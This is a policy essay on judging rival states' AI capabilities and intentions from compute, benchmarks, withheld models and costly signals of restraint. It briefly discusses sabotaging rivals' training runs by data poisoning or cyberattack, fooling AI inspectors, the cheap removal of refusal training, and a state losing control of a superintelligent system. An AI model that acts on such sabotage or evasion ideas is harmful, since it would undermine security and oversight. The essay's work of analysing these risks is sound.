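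Outsiders can learn a little from electricity use. Epoch AI finds that data centers' average draw is typically 60–80% of their capacity. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that a Harvard-led study of 403 large American sites could narrow their combined consumption only to between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours a year, depending on how heavily they were used. Outsiders mostly depend on the companies to learn how computing power is split between training and serving models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and it plans to let independent evaluators check such figures.

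### Compute and capability

Suppose an outsider somehow knew a rival's compute exactly. It would still be a loose guide to what the rival's models can do.

A single frontier model needs less compute than the size of these sites suggests. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in the essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and added that public estimates had usually been too high. If chips sustain 40% of their rated speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about 32 hours, and Horinger in about 18 days. Huawei's chips may sustain less than 40% in practice, and developers also need much more compute for experiments before the final run. Even so, Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the quality of the models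 it can train doesn't fall in the same proportion.

Kaplan's essay is mainly about a different yardstick, pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI had just published its own loss figures and proposed using them to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan objected that loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the essay, gives the comparison for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

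| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best loss by a wide margin but scored below o1 and o3. Someone watching only the pretraining would have ranked it above them. The table doesn't show that compute is unimportant, since reinforcement learning also uses it, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important input to AI research.

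Better methods also let developers do more with the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a result that took 600 chips last year takes about 100 now. An observer who knows a rival's compute but assumes last year's methods will therefore underestimate what the rival can achieve with it by a factor of about six.

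The gains can also change a comparison between two rivals. Suppose a developer had all of Horinger, and its methods were secretly ahead of those in use at Colossus 2:

| Secret lead in methods | Gain in efficiency | Horinger's effective share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7% |
| 3 months | 1.6 | 11% |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 18% |
| 12 months | 6 | 44% |
| 18 months | 14.7 | 107% |

A factor of 1.4, Epoch's usual margin for a site's power, equals only about ten weeks of progress at this rate. Once power is known to within that margin, an analyst would learn more from finding out how good the rival's methods are than from a sharper picture of its fans. The sixfold rate is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues describe their estimate as higher than earlier ones. A 12-month lead would raise Horinger's effective share to 22% at a rate of threefold a year, and to 73% at tenfold a year.

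A lead of a year or more would be hard to keep secret, because methods spread. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, yet finds the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. If both sides had equally good methods and these improved sixfold a year, a 16-fold gap would leave the weaker side about 19 months behind, or somewhat less if the leader's compute had also been growing. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published by ChinaTalk, attributes much of the difference between 19 months and six and a half to "drafting," in which Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy proven techniques and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. A follower can therefore be much more capable than one would expect from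 its compute, but part of that capability depends on the leader.

### When a capability jump becomes visible

Outsiders can measure capability more directly once a developer releases a model, by giving it tests. Any single test works only over a limited range. Ho and colleagues modeled this with an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the function that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit better scores 88%, but going from two units above the difficulty to three raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so nearly two years of progress could barely raise scores on a test that had become too easy.

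This has happened to MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% and that GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% two years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests at once, which puts old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on the continuing index built this way began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Analysts can date such a change only afterwards, because they can't tell whether one outstanding model is an exception or the start of a faster trend until several more have appeared.

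Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test show how abrupt a jump in AI performance can look. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

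With either setup, the models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it within eight months. But which developer seems to be ahead depends on the setup. Fable leads by almost nine points when both models use the standard setup, but Astra's result with an adapted setup is the highest of all. The standard results are better for comparing the two models, but the adapted result is more relevant to judging what a rival could do with its own model, because a developer would be unlikely to choose a setup that held its system back.

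Advances are also hard to date from outside, because developers may have a model for months before anyone else can test it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a commentator's blog. An outsider relying on the release would have dated the jump to June. If better methods multiply effective compute sixfold a year, those four months are equivalent to 1.8 times the compute. According to the same blog, Anthropic also postponed the start of its next training run from November to January, and nobody outside could see either date.

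Outsiders who see only released models can also misjudge the trend. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic based on internal data and interviews with staff. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who had seen only the public models could have argued that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but the unreleased models ruled this out.

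Anthropic removed much of METR's analysis before publication. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removals made the findings harder to check. Anthropic had also invited the evaluators in, which a rival government probably would not do. If that government's program had no customers, it would have no commercial reason to release a model that outsiders could test.

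## Whether AI buildups reveal intent

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival means to use AI to dominate other countries. It then learns that the rival is building an enormous data center. Suppose a state seeking dominance would have a 95% chance of building one, and a state that only wanted economic growth would have a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the government's estimate should rise only from 10% to about 10.5%.

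Measuring the site more precisely would hardly help, since a state seeking dominance and a state seeking growth would both want as many chips as they could get. The government would need evidence nine times as likely from the first kind of state as from the second to raise its suspicion of dominance-seeking from 10% to 50%. Finding no large data center would be more informative, because it would cut that suspicion roughly in half.

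### Companies and their governments

An army belongs to a government, but companies own most of the data centers that outsiders can see. A company may build a data center to sell services, overtake a competitor or win military contracts. Its government may have no plan for the resulting AI systems, or may later want them for purposes the company never considered.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays, commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, on how competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI) might affect peace. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. The political scientist Sarah Kreps notes in her essay that companies follow their own timetables and incentives, which makes it harder for governments to signal anything through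 AI development.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between American AI companies and the American state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the US government could buy powerful systems from independent companies or draw closer to those companies, and that adversaries might believe in close ties even if there were none. They cite research by W. Xiao on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected the program with American state power, although a company had built it to play a game.

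Statements by executives are poor evidence of a government's aims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that such language gives China and Russia good reason to worry. But Karl Mueller of RAND observes that companies have strong incentives to play up what AGI will do, because doing so attracts investment. An executive who wants government support also has a reason to talk about national rivalry, whatever the government intends.

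Official statements are somewhat better evidence of intent. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI, wins. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both, but judges that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. A country planning to follow would still need large data centers, so building them does not even show that a country wants to lead.

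Rival companies instead need to know whether a competitor will cut corners on safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. A company could therefore lower its standards because it wrongly expected a competitor to do so, much as a state that seeks only security arms out of fear.

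### Observations that might tell more

Other observations should separate the two kinds of state better than a data center does, though each has an innocent explanation:

| Observation | Why it may point to a bid for dominance | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret research | Rivals cannot stop a lead they don't know about | Thieves want the company's methods |
| Military control | The armed forces would get the best systems first | Soldiers and spies are better at guarding against theft and sabotage |
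| Hardened or buried sites | The owner expects its plans to provoke an attack | The owner fears attack whatever its plans |
| Remote sites | Distance makes the work easier to hide | Land and electricity are cheap, and an attack would kill fewer civilians |
| Models withheld from the public | The owner keeps an advantage for itself | The model needs more testing, or criminals could misuse it |
| Chips taken away from paying customers | The owner gives up income for a strategic goal | A company is training its next product |

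Secrecy is weak evidence of intent because ordinary businesses need it too. Brundage mentions that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. Military customers are also common. In 2025 the US Defense Department announced awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all sell mainly to civilians. A project whose only customer was the military would be much more unusual.

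A withheld model is especially hard to interpret. According to Brundage, companies sometimes used to hold back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers were getting days or weeks, partly because of competition. A long delay might therefore mean that a developer is being careful or that it is using the model privately.

Diverting chips from customers is the closest parallel in an AI buildup to the Soviet army taking trucks from the harvest in 1968. It costs money and does little to impress a foreign audience, but outsiders can rarely see it for themselves.

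A sign's value as evidence can also change with the political climate. Suppose 40% of states seeking dominance would harden their sites, but only 10% of states seeking growth. The likelihood ratio is 4, and hardening would raise the estimated probability that a state seeks dominance from 10% to 31%. Now suppose governments begin threatening to attack one another's data centers. Perhaps 60% of states seeking dominance and 45% of states seeking growth would then harden their sites. The ratio falls to 1.3, and hardening raises the probability only from 10% to 13%.

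### Why military and civilian AI look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. They classify technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely each is used across a country's economy and armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need deep access to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

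Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it occupies a small part of the economy. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector checking how a government uses a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

AI may also make other weapons harder to recognize. New software could convert a company's delivery drones or a farm's monitoring drones for reconnaissance or attack, and Vaynman and Volpe expect such conversions to take hours rather than months. An uncrewed warship needs no living quarters, so it could look much like an automated cargo ship.

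Governments can sometimes restore the difference between military and civilian versions of a technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space agencies kept using large liquid-fueled rockets above ground, which could carry heavier loads. Observers could then tell the two apart without a specially designed method.

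Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to form a "cartel" that would deliberately make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Military systems might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks. Companies would join to keep access to lucrative government markets. The scheme can work only if any advantage from cheating is small and short-lived. Another weakness is that a watermark identifies only the military systems that their owners have declared. A state planning a surprise would leave it off, so inspectors would still have to search civilian systems.

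Katzke and Futerman apply the same test to superintelligence and are more hopeful. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think observers could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI because it would need the very largest data centers and would play little part in the economy until it succeeded. They acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread across several sites would weaken this argument. The argument is already weaker because Colossus 2 could train most of Anthropic's 2026 models in a day or two each, and such a short run would be hard to distinguish from a commercial site's ordinary work.

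### Ambiguity, speed and belief

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do or intend to do. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, which saw crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that moving through this period quickly could be safer than prolonging it, as long as governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, the scale of training and similar signs. She also hopes that AGI will help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could put itself at a disadvantage.

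Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors skip tests and leaders have less time to understand what a rival has done. The Cold War powers had years to work out ideas such as mutual deterrence, but a new AI system could change the strategic position within weeks or months. In the worst case, automated systems on both sides could respond to each other and start a war before anyone intervened.

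Their forecasts differed as much as their advice. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

Both dangers can leave an observer unsure of a rival's intent. Suppose an observer initially sees a 10% chance that the rival seeks dominance. One new, independent piece of evidence arrives each month, and each is 1.5 times as likely if the rival seeks dominance as if it does not. After six months, the observer's estimate would rise to 56%. If a capability jump takes only three months, the estimate would be 27% when the jump is complete. Less ambiguous evidence and more time would both help, but Kreps's remedy makes the evidence less ambiguous at the expense of time.

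Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may differ widely from what it can do. In the same volume, James Fearon argues that AGI will not let an attacker reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never test the plan properly, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. Even if Fearon is right, a government that expects its rival to gain this ability might attack first to prevent it. Mueller therefore advises the country leading the race not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces.

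However, leaders who believe in a coming advantage would also have to think that an attack would work and be worth the risk before they went to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until there is clear evidence that a rival's systems are rapidly improving themselves.

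### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A government that cannot judge a rival's intent might try to make it matter less by threatening to wreck any project that looks too dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They think great powers are already close to this situation because data centers are hard to defend and no state would accept a rival's monopoly on superintelligence.

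The threatened measures would start with espionage, followed by secret sabotage of the rival's training, perhaps by hackers or insiders who corrupt the data. They would then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Burying a large data center to protect it could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

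For the threat of sabotage to deter anyone, observers need to know that a dangerous project exists, where it is, and when it is close enough to success to justify an attack. They also need to distinguish it from a data center used to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and hope that the threat will persuade states to accept inspections. Without inspections, a state considering sabotage would again have to judge a rival's purpose from buildings and intercepted messages.

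Because dangerous projects are likely to be rare, even a good detector would lead to many unnecessary attacks. Suppose that 10 of 500 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies detect nine of them but also wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would flag 58 projects, 49 of them harmless. Sabotaging a harmless project would give its owner a new reason to regard the attacker as hostile.

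Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur can hide behind ordinary faults. But if the developer blames bad luck, it will not learn that its rival is enforcing a limit. It may also mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate. Mueller describes a related difficulty for states trying to deter attacks on their own AI, since an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little to fear from threats of retaliation.

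Mueller and Hendrycks also disagree about hardening. Mueller regards most protective measures as fairly harmless, because a stronger data center cannot be used to invade anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of hardening could cause alarm. If a rival relies on being able to sabotage the site, hardening works like the missile shields that Jervis classed as offensive, because it removes the threat that was restraining the owner. The same site, built with the same aims, could therefore be judged harmless or alarming depending on whose reasoning is applied.

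Hendrycks and colleagues' advice on location has the same problem. They recommend building large data centers far from cities, yet they warn that China would be alarmed by an American superintelligence project in a desert compound. Someone looking at satellite images could not easily tell whether a remote site was chosen to protect civilians or to house such a project.

### When knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

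*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a more limited problem. Two competitors race to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster affecting both. Each has a certain capability and decides how much to spend on safety. Spending more makes a disaster less likely but also makes that competitor less likely to win.

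The model compares three situations: nobody knows anyone's capability, each competitor knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. When everyone's capability is known, competitors who are far apart may relax, because the leader's position is secure and the other has little chance of winning, but those who are nearly level may cut back on safety to get ahead.

In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, the competitor with even the slightest lead was certain to win, and public knowledge was generally the more dangerous, at least between bitter rivals. Emery and colleagues made the outcome depend partly on luck and found that the earlier result holds only when a small lead strongly affects who wins. When a small lead matters less, public knowledge usually makes the race safer. They also found that risk rises if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, because competitors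 who are behind take more risks with safety and each side relies on the other to be careful.

The best Chinese AI models are roughly half a year behind the American ones. We can't tell from the model whether publishing that gap makes the race safer, because nobody knows how decisive a half-year lead would be. Information about capability can also affect when a state attacks. Emery and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which the estimated time until a rival finishes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the program does. A jump in capability shortens that estimate, so it could bring on an attack without revealing anything new about the rival's aims.

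### Convincing a rival that one will hold back

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on everyone and keep that position. They are not sure such an advantage is possible. They worry that another government, fearing for its survival, might start a preventive war. They use "trampling" to mean threatening a country's survival, and "restraint" to mean deciding not to do so even when it would be easy.

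Two problems make a promise of restraint hard to believe. One is the *power shift*. A government may behave well only while others can resist it. A penalty that looks enormous today may also be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The other is the *type shift*. A restrained government can lose an election, and its leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

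A simplified version of their model shows which signals could work. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. Either would lose 30 in a preventive war and get 0 from peace without trampling.

Sunk costs cannot show that a government is restrained here, just as equal sacrifices could not identify a security seeker. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 130 because it would also keep its chance to trample. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

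A large enough penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is 50, an aggressive government still gains 50 by trampling. If it is more than 100, both kinds of government keep the promise. The rival still does not know which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. Such a penalty reveals intent only in the unusual case where an aggressive government would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use.

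A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising, because the government would put up something valuable in advance and get it back only by keeping its word.

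They also calculate how much drift in American intentions a rival could tolerate. If the rival would lose 30 from war and 150 from being trampled, it prefers war once the chance of being trampled exceeds 30/150, or 20%. So it might attack a government it knew to be restrained if it thought there was a 25% chance of an aggressive successor. This assumes that the penalty would not deter the successor. A penalty large enough to deter any aggressive government would make the type shift irrelevant.

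Reassurance is easier when the rival is uncertain. Suppose the rival puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States would then get one at 50%, and the chance that it would then trample others at 90%. Multiplying these gives a 22.5% risk, just enough for the rival to go to war. If American reassurance lowers the last figure to 40%, the overall risk falls to 10% and the rival holds back. A rival that was already certain of the first two conditions would still see a 40% risk and attack. Modest reassurance can work on an uncertain rival, but it has to come before the advantage looks certain.

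### Measures that might bind the United States

The surest form of restraint would be a "foreclosure guarantee", Patell and Guest's term for an action that makes trampling impossible. The United States might build AI systems that cannot design new superweapons, or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. But developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably, and someone with access to the model can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

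Even if the guarantee were real, a rival would have to confirm that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. Ruling out others might require monitoring most of the large computing sites in the country. A harmless system could also invent something useful in war or help build a successor without the same limits. Making each generation pass its limits on to the next would be technically very difficult, and dangerous if the limits turned out to be mistaken.

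Patell and Guest also list less ambitious measures. Diplomats could repeat assurances and learn whether anyone believes them. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution, and the Pentagon could let more members of Congress see its most secret AI weapons programs.

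Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, though the wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an AI-enabled attack, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Some of these measures could backfire, because a public rule about AI-derived weapons may lead foreigners to think such weapons are nearly ready.

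Patell and Guest also offer three more speculative ideas. Escrow and automatic degradation would supply the missing penalty, while active shields would be a foreclosure guarantee, because they would physically prevent a first strike:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. The difficulty is to find a deposit that is large enough to matter after AI has transformed the economy, and that a very powerful America could not simply take back.
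- **Active shields.** These weapons would fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the restriction or deceive the sensors, and that most of the American arsenal worked this way. A weapon that shuts down when it crosses a border would be simpler to check.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of American assets, such as the power supply of military data centers. A rival might try to set off the mechanism with false evidence.

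Patell and Guest acknowledge that no American government is likely to accept such limits today. Their model is most useful for showing why gestures that sacrifice less would not satisfy a rival already convinced of the danger. It also means an observer could check whether the penalty is still in place instead of trying to judge what the United States intends.

Companies can send costly signals too. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI. They suggested, for example, that governments could keep paying for systems to account for the chips in data centers, or invest in models whose workings people can understand. Their best-known example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after OpenAI released ChatGPT.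 They treated the delay as a credible sign of restraint because Anthropic gave up an early lead in the market.

The same delay could have alarmed a foreign government, which would have seen an American company keeping a powerful model to itself. To accept the delay as restraint, the government would have to know that Anthropic was losing business and was not using the model for something more valuable. As AI becomes more useful for research inside the company that built it, the company gives up less by delaying a release, so the delay becomes a weaker signal of restraint.

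### What verification would have to show

Brundage thinks tracking compute is a promising start, because few companies can make advanced chips and large sites are hard to hide. He doubts that outside observation alone can distinguish civilian from military use. Special hardware might help by confirming that a system has kept certain properties without revealing its other properties. Developers could also visit one another's laboratories, study safety together and announce major releases in advance.

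Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, which would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was creating dangerous new models. A state could erase the AI inspector afterwards, whereas a human inspector might remember secrets and pass them on. But both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, and each would have a reason to look for ways to fool it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification need not be very accurate. They treat a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

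But those payoffs make misplaced trust only slightly worse than an ordinary race, which contradicts their assumption that superintelligence would put other states at its owner's mercy. If holding back alone is worth −100, the required belief rises to about 93%. If a race is also very damaging, at −50, the required belief falls only to about 86%. Mutual restraint can still be the best outcome for both sides, but they would need good verification to reach it.

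They would also have to agree on what to measure, which is difficult, as Kaplan's objection to limits based on pretraining loss showed. Because developers can retrain a model after an inspection, inspectors would learn little from a single visit about the system a government might use a month later.

An early agreement between Washington and Beijing avoided most of these problems because it was narrow. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Each government has its own reasons to want this, so the promise was easy to make and reveals little about what either intends to do with advanced AI. Mueller recommends further talks on shared risks, partly because such talks might make peace more attractive to a country that expects to lose the AI race.

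### Where the comparison with armies fails

Grabo argued that an extraordinary military buildup was a sign of intent because of its cost. Data centers can earn money every day, so spending on them is weak evidence of a plan for war, even when it exceeds the cost of an army.

An army also has to move supplies and call up reservists before it attacks, and warning analysts can watch for those steps. A government that wanted to use an AI system for a cyberattack might only need to give new instructions to chips that were serving customers the day before. It would not have to move the chips, and it could wait years before using them this way.

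A government that masses troops usually has a plan for them, even if the plan is conditional. It may have no plan for superintelligence, because nobody knows what superintelligence would make possible. Its intentions could form after it has the capability, which is why a shift in a rival's type, meaning its underlying aims, is so troublesome. Secret nuclear programs may be a better comparison than armies here, since governments have considered attacking them long before the country building them had a weapon or a plan to use one.

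AI buildups differ most from military ones when the rival means no harm. If an observer could be certain that an army's commanders would never order an attack, the army would pose little danger. But Hendrycks et al. and Rendall et al. both warn that a state could lose control of a superintelligent system it had built for peaceful reasons. A neighbor would then have to judge how carefully the rival was working, as well as what it wanted.
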